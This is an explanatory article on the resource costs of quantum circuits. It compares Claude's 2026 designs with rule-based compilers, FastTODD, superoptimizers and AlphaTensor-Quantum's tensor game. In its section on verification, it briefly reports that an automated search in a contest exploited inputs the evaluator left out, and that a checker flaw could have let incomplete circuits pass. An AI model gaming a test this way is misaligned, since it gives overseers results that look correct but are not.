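# Claude's quantum circuit designs compared with AlphaTensor-Quantum and other automated circuit optimizers

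## What a quantum circuit costs and why reducing the cost is hard

*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's general language model, designed quantum circuits that need fewer resources than the best published ones on seven of eight tasks. For the eighth task, finding reciprocals modulo a prime number, the search produced a new architecture. Specialized programs had already been shrinking quantum circuits for years. They include compilers that apply fixed rewriting rules and AlphaTensor-Quantum, a Google DeepMind system described in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024). To understand what Claude did differently and whether its results can fairly be compared with the older ones, we first need to know what makes a quantum circuit resource-intensive.

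### Qubits, gates and error correction

A bit in an ordinary computer holds 0 or 1. A qubit can also hold a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each value has a numerical weight called its amplitude. A register of n qubits can hold a combination of all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but measurement returns one of those strings at random and erases the rest. Amplitudes can be positive, negative or complex, so they can reinforce or cancel one another when different paths through a computation arrive at the same string. Quantum algorithms use this effect, called interference, to concentrate probability on useful outcomes before the measurement, as Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) explain in *ECDSA.Fail*, a study of a public contest in circuit design.

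A quantum circuit is a fixed sequence of gates, which are elementary operations on a few qubits. The CNOT gate flips its second qubit when the first holds 1. The Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 or 1 into an equal superposition of both. The S and T gates keep 0 as 0 and 1 as 1 but rotate the amplitude of 1, by a quarter turn for S and an eighth of a turn for T. The Toffoli gate flips its target qubit when both control qubits hold 1, so a target that starts at 0 ends up holding the logical AND of the controls. CNOT, Hadamard, S and everything built from them are called Clifford gates, a group that excludes T and Toffoli.

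That distinction matters because of error correction. Physical qubits are too noisy for a long computation, so a useful machine would encode each logical qubit in many physical ones and check them constantly. Existing machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). Gidney and Fowler (2018), in *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ> to 2|T> transformation*, estimated that a chemistry calculation on 123 logical qubits would take about 343,000 physical ones, or nearly 2,800 for each logical qubit. Circuit designers work in logical qubits, and a plain "qubit" in a cost figure means a logical one.

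In the surface code, a leading error-correction scheme that arranges physical qubits in a flat grid, Clifford gates require few resources. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) explains that software can keep track of the simplest ones instead of the hardware performing them, and that a CNOT takes little more than merging and splitting patches of the grid. The T gate can't be performed as directly. The machine has to prepare an extra qubit in a particular superposition, called a magic state or T state, and then use it up. A CNOT links the T state to the data, and the result of a measurement then determines whether the data needs an S gate as a correction.

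Those steps take little space and time compared with making a T state that is nearly free of error. The traditional method, distillation, checks many error-prone T states together and discards the batch if the check fails. Gidney and Fowler estimate that one distillation factory takes up about a hundred times the space and time of a CNOT between neighbouring qubits. A designer can't just avoid T gates, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates.

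The hundredfold figure is now dated. In *Magic state cultivation*, Gidney, Shutty and Jones (2024) grow a single T state inside one patch of the surface code, using roughly as many physical gates as a CNOT of the same reliability. *Bridging Superconducting and Neutral-Atom Platforms for Efficient Fault-Tolerant Quantum Architectures* (2026) cites nearly 5,000 physical qubits for a representative distillation protocol and 463 for cultivation, though cultivation has to discard attempts that fail a check. *FTCircuitBench* (2026) describes the gap in resources between T and Clifford gates as narrowing. Designers still count T or Toffoli gates first, but the argument for counting only those gates is weaker than it was, and the number of qubits matters more.

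### Arithmetic without branching or overwriting

Many quantum algorithms use most of their resources for ordinary arithmetic on numbers in superposition. Gu and colleagues identify two constraints on this arithmetic that ordinary programs do not face.

A quantum circuit cannot branch on its data. A classical program can inspect a value and skip the steps it does not need, but a quantum register in superposition holds many values, and measuring it would destroy all but one. The circuit therefore contains the gates for every branch, including branches that matter only for rare inputs, and uses control qubits to switch them on or off. Loops have a similar problem. Long and colleagues point out that a procedure whose length depends on its input, such as Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, has to run for a fixed number of rounds that covers all supported inputs. If a small failure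 rate is acceptable, the designer can leave out some of the gates for rare cases.

A quantum circuit cannot overwrite or discard a value. Every quantum operation except measurement is reversible, but erasing a register is not, because many different contents would lead to the same blank state. Intermediate results therefore accumulate until the circuit clears them reversibly.

A small example shows what this costs. Suppose a circuit should flip a target qubit t when three qubits a, b and c all hold 1. A Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the circuit borrows an ancilla, a scratch qubit s that starts at 0:

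1. A Toffoli gate with controls a and b flips s, which now holds a AND b.
2. A Toffoli gate with controls s and c flips t. This step uses the intermediate value.
3. Another Toffoli gate with controls a and b flips s back to 0.

The circuit uses three Toffoli gates and five qubits. An ordinary program would stop after step 2, because t is already correct. A quantum circuit can't, because the value left in s can prevent interference. Suppose b is 1 and a is in superposition. Without step 3, s would be 0 in the branch where a is 0, and 1 in the branch where a is 1. Two branches interfere only if they end up agreeing on every qubit, so these two couldn't interfere, whatever the algorithm later did to a. Step 3 removes the leftover value from s, which is called uncomputation. Long and colleagues trace the general method to Bennett: compute, copy out the answer, then run the computation in reverse.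 This roughly doubles the number of gates.

*Halving the cost of quantum addition* (Gidney, 2017) recast an earlier construction by Jones as a general way to avoid the Toffoli gate that erases s. Instead of step 3, the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to s and measures it. The result is 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever a and b hold, so the measurement reveals nothing about them. If the result is 0, no correction is necessary. If it is 1, the branch in which a and b are both 1 has picked up a minus sign, which a controlled-Z gate on a and b removes by flipping the sign of only that branch. Controlled-Z is a Clifford gate, so the example now uses two Toffoli gates, still on five qubits. This technique, called measurement-based uncomputation, can erase an AND without a Toffoli gate but cannot compute an AND in the first place.

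Undoing a whole subroutine can still take T gates. *Sum-of-squares compilation of matrix-model dynamics for NISQ and fault-tolerant hardware* (2026) gives the example of an adder, which creates carry bits with AND operations and erases them before it finishes. Running the adder backwards creates and erases the same carry bits, so it takes as many T gates as running it forwards. Gidney's variant, which writes the sum into a fresh register, takes no T gates to undo, but it occupies the extra register until then.

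### Exchange rates between gates and qubits

Some optimizers report T gates and others Toffoli gates, and the conversion rate between them depends on what the designer assumes about the machine. Ruiz and colleagues note that a Toffoli gate takes at least seven T gates if the circuit has no spare ancillas. It takes four with a gadget, a replacement that uses ancillas and measurement to save T gates. With a suitable magic-state factory, a Toffoli gate is equivalent to about two T gates.

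That last rate is an accounting equivalence and doesn't come from an actual circuit with two T gates. Gidney and Fowler designed a factory that combines eight lower-grade T states into one CCZ state, the resource that a Toffoli gate consumes. They then showed how to convert one CCZ state into two T states, using another T state that comes out unchanged. A machine with such a factory could therefore have made two T states from each CCZ state it uses for a Toffoli gate.

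So 1,000 separate Toffoli gates count as 7,000, 4,000 or 2,000 T gates, depending on the convention. Comparing a figure in the first convention with one in the last gives an apparent saving of 71 per cent, even if the circuit's logic is unchanged.

Reducing the number of gates often requires more qubits. The older Cuccaro adder adds two n-bit numbers with about 2n Toffoli gates, or 8n T gates, and passes the carries along within the registers that hold the numbers. Gidney's adder needs about n ANDs, or 4n T gates, but uses n ancillas. For 256-bit numbers, the Cuccaro adder uses roughly 512 Toffoli gates and 512 qubits, while Gidney's uses roughly 256 ANDs and 768 qubits.

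Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what else the machine could do with 256 qubits, such as making T states. Gidney estimated that holding one ancilla for one measurement step uses resources that could have made 1/480 of a T state. On that basis, adding n-bit numbers with the new adder effectively uses n²/480 + 4n T states, which exceeds the old adder's 8n when n is above 1,920. A hybrid of the two designs should switch between them at 960 bits, or at about 5,760 if the machine can store idle qubits compactly. Gidney warned that the threshold would fall as T states took fewer resources to make. Cultivation has since reduced those resources, which favours designs that use fewer qubits.

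The 2026 agent searches on arithmetic circuits reduce this trade-off to one number. Long and colleagues' contest minimized the Toffoli count multiplied by the peak qubit count, which is the largest number of qubits in use at any one moment. The search with Claude used the same score, according to a report from Taiwan, *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026). On its own, the older 256-bit adder scores about 262,000 and Gidney's about 197,000. The comparison can shift inside a larger circuit, because the score depends on the whole circuit's peak qubit count. Ancillas that an adder borrows while other parts of the circuit are using few qubits add nothing to the score, so a designer can lower it by changing when values are held in qubits as well as by removing gates.

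The product is a rough guide to the size of a real machine. Long and colleagues note that it leaves out circuit depth, parallelism, routing, memory access and the overhead of error correction. Two circuits with the same product could take very different times to run if only one can execute its Toffoli gates in parallel.

### Why nobody can simply compute the cheapest circuit

With a cost fixed, one might hope for a program that takes any circuit and returns the cheapest equivalent. van de Wetering and Amy (2023), in *Optimising quantum circuits is generally hard*, proved that finding the lowest T-count is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no efficient general method is known. Their argument is short. Take any logical formula f, and ask whether some input x makes it true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard search. From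 f one can quickly build a circuit C_f, with one extra qubit y, that changes no bits and only rotates amplitudes:

$$C_f|x,y\rangle = e^{i\frac{\pi}{4}(1-2y)f(x)}|x,y\rangle$$

If f is never true, the circuit does nothing and needs no T gates. If f is always true, the circuit amounts to one Clifford gate on y and also needs no T gates. If f is true for some inputs and false for others, the circuit is not Clifford and needs at least one T gate. A program that could find the minimum T-count would therefore settle whether f is satisfiable, with one extra evaluation of f to tell the first two cases apart. The argument depends only on whether the minimum is zero, so even deciding whether a circuit needs any T gates is hard.

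A similar construction works for Toffoli gates. The result for T gates also holds if the optimized circuit may deviate slightly from the original, as long as the deviation is small on every input. The arithmetic circuits of 2026 may fail completely on a small share of inputs, a case the theorem does not directly cover.

NP-hardness describes the worst case and doesn't rule out large improvements to particular circuits. But van de Wetering and Amy report that methods which guarantee a minimum T-count become infeasible beyond a couple of qubits, and that the stronger approximate methods require too much computation beyond roughly 50. The contest circuit of Long and colleagues works on two registers of 256 qubits each, before any ancillas. At that size, a new record shows that the baseline, the earlier published design, was not optimal, but how far the record itself is from optimal is generally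 unknown.

Checking that a proposed circuit is correct is also hard. A direct simulation has to track an amplitude for every bit string, and 512 qubits have 2⁵¹² of them, a number with 155 digits. Gu and colleagues observe that automated optimizers have typically avoided this problem by applying only rewriting steps known to preserve what a circuit does. This guarantees a correct result but limits the program to variations on the design it started from. A circuit that a language model proposes from scratch has no such guarantee, so it has to be tested separately.

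Arithmetic circuits allow such a test because they use quantum effects sparingly. Long and colleagues rely on kickmix circuits, which contain gates that turn one bit string into another, gates that only change a phase, and the measurements and corrections of measurement-based uncomputation. A single input string never becomes a superposition of more than a few strings, so an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit gate by gate and check that the answer is right, every ancilla has returned to 0 and no stray phase remains. Quantum operations are linear, so a circuit that passes the test on every input string would also be correct on every superposition of them.

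However, no evaluator can try all 2⁵¹² strings, and an automated search may exploit the inputs that a sample leaves out. Crichigno and Flammia (2026) note in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* that the contest produced approximate circuits tuned to the inputs the evaluator tested. They chose problems that an ordinary computer can check exactly, without simulating a quantum state. Even so, the first draft of one of their checkers compared phases and ignored the circuit's other effects on its qubits, so a circuit that skipped its uncomputation would have passed at half the cost.

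## Compilers that search with fixed rewriting rules

A conventional optimizer starts from a finished circuit and looks for a group of gates that matches one side of a known identity. It substitutes the other side, which leaves the operation of the whole circuit unchanged, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. For example, two consecutive Hadamard gates on the same qubit cancel, as do two identical consecutive CNOTs. A slightly larger rule applies to a CNOT with a Hadamard gate before and after it on both qubits. The optimizer deletes all four Hadamards and swaps the CNOT's control and target.

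### Merging T gates that act on the same parity

Phase folding is the basic way to remove T gates. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and CNOT gates do nothing except write parities into qubits. Take two qubits that hold the bits a and b:

1. A CNOT from the first qubit to the second makes the second hold the parity a ⊕ b.
2. A T gate acts on the second qubit.
3. The same CNOT again restores b.
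4. A CNOT from the second qubit to the first makes the first hold a ⊕ b.
5. A T gate acts on the first qubit.
6. The same CNOT again restores a.

The two T gates are on different qubits, but each rotates the amplitude by an eighth of a turn exactly when a ⊕ b is 1. Together they make a quarter turn, which is an S gate. The optimizer puts an S gate in step 2 and deletes steps 4 to 6, and the T-count falls from two to zero. This works even if hundreds of other gates lie between the two T gates, because the optimizer tracks only the parities and the total rotation on each. Hadamard gates can prevent these merges. A Hadamard gate puts its qubit in a new superposition that needs a new label, and T gates whose parities contain different labels can't merge.

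The same bookkeeping explains why a Toffoli gate takes seven T gates. With a Hadamard gate before and after it on the target, a Toffoli becomes a CCZ gate, which makes a half turn when three bits a, b and c are all 1. Counted in eighths of a turn, as Vandaele (2024), in *Lower T-count with faster algorithms*, sets out, that is

$$4abc = a+b+c-(a\oplus b)-(a\oplus c)-(b\oplus c)+(a\oplus b\oplus c)$$

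The right-hand side has seven parities, and each takes one T gate or its inverse. The parities are all different, so folding can't reduce the T count of a single Toffoli. If a second Toffoli has the same controls a and b but a different target d, both Toffolis use the parities a, b and a ⊕ b. The two T gates on each shared parity merge into an S gate, which reduces the total from 14 T gates to eight.

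### Simplifying the circuit as a diagram

PyZX, an open-source program, folds phases in a way that is less easily blocked. It redraws the circuit in the ZX-calculus, which represents a circuit as a network of nodes carrying rotation angles and has rules for merging and removing nodes. *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus* (Kissinger and van de Wetering, 2019) introduced the method. PyZX gives each angle a name instead of a number, simplifies the network, and records which named angles are combined. It then writes the combined angle at one of the old positions in the original circuit and zero at the other. *Causal flow preserving optimisation of quantum circuits in the ZX-calculus* (2023) explains that the process must stop because each simplification removes a node.

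On most of their benchmark circuits, Kissinger and van de Wetering matched or beat the earlier ancilla-free methods, by up to 50 per cent. Their technique, phase teleportation, leaves all other gates in place. *Vanishing 2-Qubit Gates with Non-Simplification ZX-Rules* (2022) points out that the number of two-qubit gates therefore doesn't change at this stage, although a later clean-up often works better because fewer T gates block it.

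### TODD and its faster successors

The T-count of the two Toffolis with shared controls can go lower than folding allows. Their eight remaining parities are c, d, a ⊕ c, b ⊕ c, a ⊕ d, b ⊕ d, a ⊕ b ⊕ c and a ⊕ b ⊕ d. Adding c to each of them makes the first empty, so it needs no gate. The other seven become the parities of a single Toffoli with controls a and b and the combined target c ⊕ d, which does the same job as the original pair with a T-count of seven.

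TODD ("third order duplicate and destroy"), an algorithm by Heyfron and Campbell, searches for such moves systematically. It writes the circuit as a table with one row for each qubit and one column for each T gate, where a column has a 1 for each qubit in that gate's parity. It picks two columns and looks for a set of columns that contains exactly one of them and to which it can add their difference without changing the operation, apart from Clifford gates. This makes the two columns identical, and TODD deletes both. A move is allowed if, for every choice of up to three rows, the number of columns with a 1 in all of those rows does not change between even and odd.

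Such moves can save gates that local rules would miss. One of Vandaele's theorems implies that two Toffoli gates with no shared qubits need at most 13 T gates in total, rather than 14.

TODD's weakness is its running time, which in the worst case grows as n³m⁵ for n qubits and m T gates. A circuit with twice as many T gates can therefore take 32 times as long. Vandaele reorganized the search to get FastTODD, whose running time grows as n⁴m³, and loosened the conditions so that it finds moves TODD misses. The running time of a simpler algorithm, TOHPE, grows as n²m³. On one modular arithmetic circuit, TODD took almost 17 hours to reduce the T gates from 237 to 168, while FastTODD reached 161 in 41 seconds.

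All three algorithms work only on circuits without Hadamard gates. The usual workaround replaces each Hadamard between the first and last T gates with an ancilla, a controlled-Z gate and a measurement, which adds one qubit each time. The reductions in T gates depend heavily on these extra qubits. On a 28-qubit modular adder with 1,011 T gates, FastTODD reduces the count to 575 with 304 ancillas but only to 1,009 without any. If all the ancillas were in use at once, T gates multiplied by qubits would come to about 191,000 with them and 28,000 without, making the version with fewer T gates nearly seven times worse by that measure.

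### FastTODD and AlphaTensor-Quantum, circuit by circuit

Vandaele compared FastTODD with AlphaTensor-Quantum, which treats removing T gates as a game for a neural network. He excluded gadgets that implement a Toffoli with four T gates instead of seven, arguing that they lower the T count but can roughly double the number of raw magic states that distillation consumes per Toffoli.

FastTODD and AlphaTensor-Quantum have 26 benchmark circuits in common, not counting a family of multipliers. FastTODD has the lower T-count on seven, AlphaTensor-Quantum on one, and they tie on 18. FastTODD took less than about a second on each circuit where they tied. The table lists the eight circuits on which they differ, and its qubit counts include the ancillas for Hadamard gates.

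| Circuit | Qubits | T-count at start | TODD | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | FastTODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder, 8 bits | 61 | 173 | 128 (5,580 s) | 139 | 119 (1 s) |
| QCLA adder, 10 bits | 61 | 162 | 111 (4,216 s) | 135 | 107 (4 s) |
| Hamming 15, medium | 71 | 212 | 148 (21,472 s) | 156 | 137 (19 s) |
| Grover 5 | 77 | 166 | 144 (6,749 s) | 152 | 143 (3 s) |
| QCLA modular adder, 7 bits | 84 | 237 | 168 (60,415 s) | 199 | 161 (41 s) |
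| Modular adder 1024 | 332 | 1,011 | 957 (stopped at 24 h) | 762 | 575 (stopped at 24 h) |
| Hamming 15, high | 351 | 1,019 | 1,001 (stopped at 24 h) | 773 | 643 (stopped at 24 h) |
| Hamming 15, low | 46 | 97 | 76 (453 s) | 73 | 77 (under 1 s) |

The seven circuits on which FastTODD wins all have more than 60 qubits, and the other 19 have 50 or fewer. Ruiz and colleagues had to split some circuits into parts to keep AlphaTensor-Quantum's running time reasonable, and a T gate in one part can't cancel against a T gate in another. Vandaele also prepared the circuits with a newer routine that minimizes the number of Hadamard gates. Even the old TODD beats AlphaTensor-Quantum on five of the seven after that preparation, so FastTODD's better search probably accounts for only part of its lead.

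The result reverses for multiplication in the finite fields GF(2ⁿ), an operation used in attacks on elliptic curve cryptography. AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits have fewer T gates than FastTODD's at all nine sizes from n = 2 to n = 10, with 196 against 315 at the largest. Vandaele then gave FastTODD a better multiplier to start from. With it, FastTODD reached 207 T gates at n = 10, won at n = 3 and tied at n = 2, but AlphaTensor-Quantum stayed ahead at the other seven sizes. Vandaele's explanation is that AlphaTensor-Quantum rebuilds the Hadamard-free part of a circuit from scratch, so a poor starting circuit doesn't affect its result, while FastTODD edits the circuit it is given.

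Ruiz and colleagues did not publish running times, so speeds can't be compared directly. The nearest substitute is timings from *Reusability Report*, for which Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) ran a reduced public version of AlphaTensor-Quantum on one A100 graphics processor. Without gadgets, it reached the published T-counts on three small circuits after 105, 676 and 1,159 seconds of training. FastTODD gets the same counts on those circuits in a fraction of a second. Zen and colleagues conclude that the computation AlphaTensor-Quantum requires is likely justified only for important building blocks that many programs reuse.

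The method in *Tensor Decomposition for Non-Clifford Gate Minimization* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2026) later extended the lead of the algorithms that need little computation. It counts Toffoli gates directly. It writes the circuit's phase as a sum of products of three bits and looks for changes of variable that leave fewer products, much as abc + abd becomes ab(c + d). Of 25 standard circuits, it matches AlphaTensor-Quantum's Toffoli count on 18 and beats it on the seven large circuits in the table. Most runs took under a minute on one ordinary processor, but the modular adder took over four hours.

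Their results also gave TODD better starting points. Khoruzhii and colleagues report lower T-counts than before on four circuits, but the gains are small. For example, the count for the 8-bit adder fell from 119 to 117. One of the four, the 10-bit adder, only equals the 107 in Vandaele's table. Automated search still falls short on the finite-field multipliers. At n = 10 their search needs 39 Toffolis, fewer than AlphaTensor-Quantum's 46, but mathematicians have had a construction with 33 since 2009.

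### Optimizers that generate their own rules

PyZX and TODD rely on identities that people worked out, whereas a superoptimizer finds its own. *Quartz* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a superoptimizer that builds small circuits one gate at a time and runs each on the same random input to get a numerical fingerprint. Circuits with different fingerprints can't be equal. An automated theorem prover then checks whether circuits with matching fingerprints are equal for all inputs and all rotation angles, and each confirmed pair becomes a rule. This takes under 30 minutes on 128 processor cores. Quartz then searches over sequences of rules, backtracking when a sequence brings no improvement. On 26 circuits, it cut the number of gates by an average of 29, 30 and 49 per cent for three different gate sets, compared with 27, 23 and 39 per cent for existing optimizers.

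*Synthesizing Quantum-Circuit Optimizers* (Xu, Molavi and colleagues, 2023) presents QUESO, which replaces the theorem prover with a randomized test that is correct with high probability. In 1.2 minutes, QUESO generates an optimizer for IBM's machines that beats leading compilers such as IBM's Qiskit on 85 per cent of a varied set of circuits. *Optimizing Quantum Circuits, Fast and Slow* (Xu, Molavi and colleagues, 2024) presents GUOQ, which combines fast rewriting rules with a slower method called resynthesis. Resynthesis cuts out a small piece of the circuit, works out what the piece does, and searches from scratch for a shorter circuit with the same effect.

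*Synthesis of Compact and Expressive Quantum-Circuit Optimizations* (Qiang and Gu, 2026) describes QSymb, the newest of these programs. Its rules contain a placeholder that stands for any subcircuit meeting a stated condition. For example, two identical CNOTs cancel if they commute with the subcircuit between them. One such rule covers infinitely many cases that Quartz would have to list separately. For one IBM gate set, QSymb removes an average of 27 per cent of two-qubit gates. With the same gate set, it does strictly better than GUOQ on 67 per cent of circuits, and better than Quartz, QUESO and two industrial compilers on 82 to 90 per cent.

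These percentages can't be compared with those for TODD, because superoptimizers mostly count all gates or two-qubit gates, which matter on today's noisy machines. A 30 per cent cut in those gates may leave the T-count unchanged.

### Learning which rule to apply

With thousands of rules, it is hard to choose the order in which to apply them. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Quarl*, measured this difficulty on a circuit of three Toffolis, written with 58 gates, for which Quartz supplies 6,206 rules. About 162 million circuits lie within seven steps of it. For more than half of a random sample of these circuits, no sequence of four or fewer steps reduced the number of gates. An optimizer that rejects every step that adds gates soon gets stuck. Without such steps, the best circuit found had 46 gates, while allowing them brought the count down to 36.

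Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, is one way to find these detours. In 2021, Fösel and colleagues applied it to rewriting steps. In Quarl, a neural network picks a gate based on the gates around it, then picks a rule to apply there. The reward is the change in the number of gates. On the gate set used for the 58-gate example, Quarl removed 35.8 per cent of gates on average, compared with 28.3 per cent for the best existing optimizer. It also learned to combine small local steps to merge distant rotations, as phase folding does. Programmers normally have to code this ability by hand.

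Agents can also work on ZX diagrams instead of circuits. *Reinforcement Learning Based Quantum Circuit Optimization via ZX-Calculus* (2023) recommends phase teleportation as a first pass, because the T gates it removes would otherwise block many of the later simplifications. In all these systems the learned part chooses only which rewrite to apply next, so a badly trained network wastes time but can't produce a wrong circuit.

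### What exact rewriting guarantees and what it rules out

The guarantee of a correct output depends on the correctness of the rules. Hietala, Rand and colleagues (2023) formally proved their optimizer's transformations correct in *A Verified Optimizer for Quantum Circuits*, and Quartz verifies its rules with a theorem prover. QUESO's guarantee is probabilistic, and GUOQ's resynthesis may introduce an error of up to 10⁻⁸. The output can sometimes be checked separately. *Reducing 2-QuBit Gate Count for ZX-Calculus based Quantum Circuit Optimization* (2023) joins each optimized circuit to the reverse of the original and confirms that the pair simplifies to the identity.

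The starting design can severely limit how much these compilers improve a circuit. The standard multiplier for GF(2⁵¹²) has 1,048,576 T gates, and FastTODD removed about one per cent of them in 24 hours. Vandaele then started from a different multiplication method, which splits each product into three half-size products instead of four, and after 24 hours FastTODD had reached 91,931 T gates. The two multipliers compute the same function, so exact rewrites could in principle turn the first into the second, but the search never came close to doing so.

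Quartz and similar programs cannot find some other savings even in principle, because they accept only rewrites that are correct for every input, including inputs that never occur. For example, measurement-based uncomputation can replace the Toffoli that clears an ancilla only because the ancilla is known to hold the AND of two other qubits. The replacement would be wrong for an arbitrary ancilla, so a rule generator that compares small circuits in isolation has to reject it. These programs also cannot remove gates needed only for a few rare inputs, however many gates that would save.

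## AlphaTensor-Quantum: gate reduction as a game on tensors

AlphaTensor-Quantum replaces a circuit's T gates with a description of their combined effect, then searches for a shorter list of T gates with the same effect, rather than editing the circuit gate by gate. Ruiz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and the University of Amsterdam set up this search as a one-player game and trained a neural network to play it. They adapted AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind program that looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaTensor was a version of AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

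### From a circuit to a cube of bits

The game handles only CNOT and T gates, so the Hadamard gates have to go first. The preparation uses the same tools as the conventional compilers:

1. Phase teleportation, the method in PyZX, merges as many T gates as it can.
2. A second routine rearranges the circuit so that as few Hadamards as possible lie between the first and last T gates.
3. The usual workaround replaces each Hadamard that is still in that stretch with an ancilla and a measurement.
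4. The remaining Clifford gates move to the beginning or the end, which leaves one block of CNOT and T gates in the middle.

The program doesn't count Clifford gates, so it ignores everything outside the block. Inside the block, each T gate rotates the phase by an eighth of a turn when the parity of a particular subset of the qubits is 1. The sum of these rotations is the block's phase polynomial, which gives the total rotation for each input string.

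Different sets of parities can add up to the same rotation, so the next step is to write the polynomial in a form that has only one version. To do this, the program turns parities into products:

$$x\oplus y = x+y-2xy$$

$$x\oplus y\oplus z = x+y+z-2xy-2xz-2yz+4xyz$$

The coefficient doubles with each extra bit in a product. A product of four bits would have a coefficient of 8, and eight eighths of a turn change nothing. Every block of CNOT and T gates therefore reduces to products of at most three bits:

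$$\phi(x)=\frac{\pi}{4}\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i+2\sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\,x_ix_j+4\sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk}\,x_ix_jx_k\Big)$$

Here π/4 is an eighth of a turn, and a, b and c are whole-number coefficients for which only being odd or even matters. An even a requires only S gates and an even b only controlled-Z gates, both of which are Clifford gates, while an even c has no effect. An odd a requires a T gate. An odd b requires a controlled-S (CS) gate, which makes a quarter turn when both of its qubits hold 1. An odd c requires a CCZ gate, which is closely related to the Toffoli gate.

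One bit for each coefficient is therefore enough. For N qubits, the program stores these bits in an N × N × N cube called the signature tensor. The entry at position (i, i, i) is 1 if the a coefficient for qubit i is odd. Entries with two different indices record the b coefficients in the same way, and entries with three record the c coefficients. The order of the indices doesn't matter, so the cube is symmetric. Two blocks perform the same operation, apart from Clifford gates, exactly when they have the same signature tensor.

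A single T gate has a very simple tensor. If u is the vector with a 1 for each qubit in the gate's parity, the tensor has a 1 at (i, j, k) whenever u has a 1 in all three of those places. The usual notation for this tensor is u⊗u⊗u. For a block with R T gates, the signature tensor is the sum

$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u^{(r)}\otimes u^{(r)}\otimes u^{(r)}\pmod 2$$

Any other list of vectors with the same sum describes a valid replacement for the block, with one T gate for each vector. Minimizing the block's T-count therefore means finding the shortest such list. The columns of TODD's table are the same kind of vectors, but TODD starts with the original circuit's list and shortens it, while AlphaTensor-Quantum starts with only the sum.

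### The game for a single CCZ gate

Ruiz and colleagues call the game TensorGame. It starts with the signature tensor. In each move, the player chooses a vector u and subtracts u⊗u⊗u, which flips the tensor's bits wherever u⊗u⊗u has a 1. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the game ends when every entry is zero. The chosen vectors then form a valid decomposition of the signature tensor, and the total reward is minus the number of T gates. If the player reaches the move limit before the tensor is zero, it receives an extra penalty.

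Take one CCZ gate on qubits a, b and c. Its phase polynomial is 4abc, and its tensor has 27 entries. Six of them are 1, namely those whose three indices are all different. The following seven moves clear the board:

| Move | Vector | Parity | 1s on the board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | a | 7 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | b | 8 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | c | 9 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | a ⊕ b | 13 |
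| 5 | (1, 0, 1) | a ⊕ c | 19 |
| 6 | (1, 1, 1) | a ⊕ b ⊕ c | 8 |
| 7 | (0, 1, 1) | b ⊕ c | 0 |

These are the seven parities in the formula for 4abc, one for each T gate in a Toffoli. The board gains 1s for five moves before it empties. Every possible first move adds 1s, so a player who always tried to remove as many as possible would have no guidance. Playing well requires planning several moves ahead, as in chess or Go.

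### The discount for Toffoli gates

Each move earns a reward of −1, so a CCZ gate, which takes seven moves, would score −7. Ruiz and colleagues wanted it to score −2, to match the resources a Toffoli gadget uses on a machine with a suitable magic-state factory, so they added a bonus. After every move, the program checks whether the last seven vectors have the form a, b, c, a+b, a+c, a+b+c, b+c, where a, b and c are linearly independent. If so, the seventh move earns +4 instead of −1, and the seven moves total −6 + 4 = −2.

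The CS gate similarly counts as 2 T gates instead of 3. Its vectors are a, b and a+b, and the third move has a reward of 0. Each vector can belong to only one gadget.

The seven vectors of a Toffoli would work in any order, and they wouldn't have to be consecutive. Ruiz and colleagues required one order because it makes the pattern easier for the network to learn. This order also keeps the CS pattern from appearing inside the Toffoli pattern, which would cause some of the Toffoli's vectors to be counted toward a CS gate.

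With the discount, a longer game can score better than a shorter one. One of the benchmark circuits, Barenco Toffoli 3, needs 13 moves without gadgets. With gadgets, the best solution is two Toffoli patterns, which take 14 moves but count as only 4. The network has to learn when a longer game is better, and its only information about gadgets comes from these rewards and the training examples that contain them.

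The fair baseline for a T-count "with gadgets" is therefore the original circuit's T-count, with each Toffoli counted as it is in the gadget version. T-counts from older programs that counted a Toffoli as seven T gates are not comparable.

### How the program learns to play

For 60 qubits, the player can choose from about 10¹⁸ vectors. The original AlphaTensor picked three vectors in each move, which would cube the number of possible moves. Because the signature tensor is symmetric, AlphaTensor-Quantum needs only one. It still can't list every move, so its neural network generates each vector in pieces, ten bits at a time for 60 qubits.

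The network receives the current tensor, the last 20 moves and a number showing how far the game has gone. It returns a probability for each possible next move and a forecast of the remaining reward. Its main layers use attention, the mechanism behind language models, to pass information along the rows and columns of the tensor. After each pass, the network mixes every slice of its data with the mirror image of that slice. Ruiz and colleagues found that this step, which reflects the symmetry of the problem, made learning noticeably more accurate while barely reducing speed.

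Before each move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 800 continuations. Each simulation favors moves that have scored well so far, that the network assigns high probability, and that earlier simulations have not explored much. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates how the game will end from there, and the program updates the scores of all the moves that led to it. The program then picks its move mostly by how often the simulations visited each option.

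Training uses two kinds of problems. The program makes the synthetic kind by choosing a list of random vectors and adding them up. The sum is the problem, and the network learns to imitate the original list, which is a known answer but not necessarily the shortest. For each experiment, Ruiz and colleagues generated five million of these problems, each with up to 125 vectors, and included at least one gadget in 90 per cent of them.

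The other problems are the circuits the researchers want to optimize. Thousands of copies of the program, called actors, play these tensors repeatedly, and the network learns from their games. There is no separate test set because the goal is to find a good list for these particular circuits. Each application, such as addition or chemistry, gets its own network.

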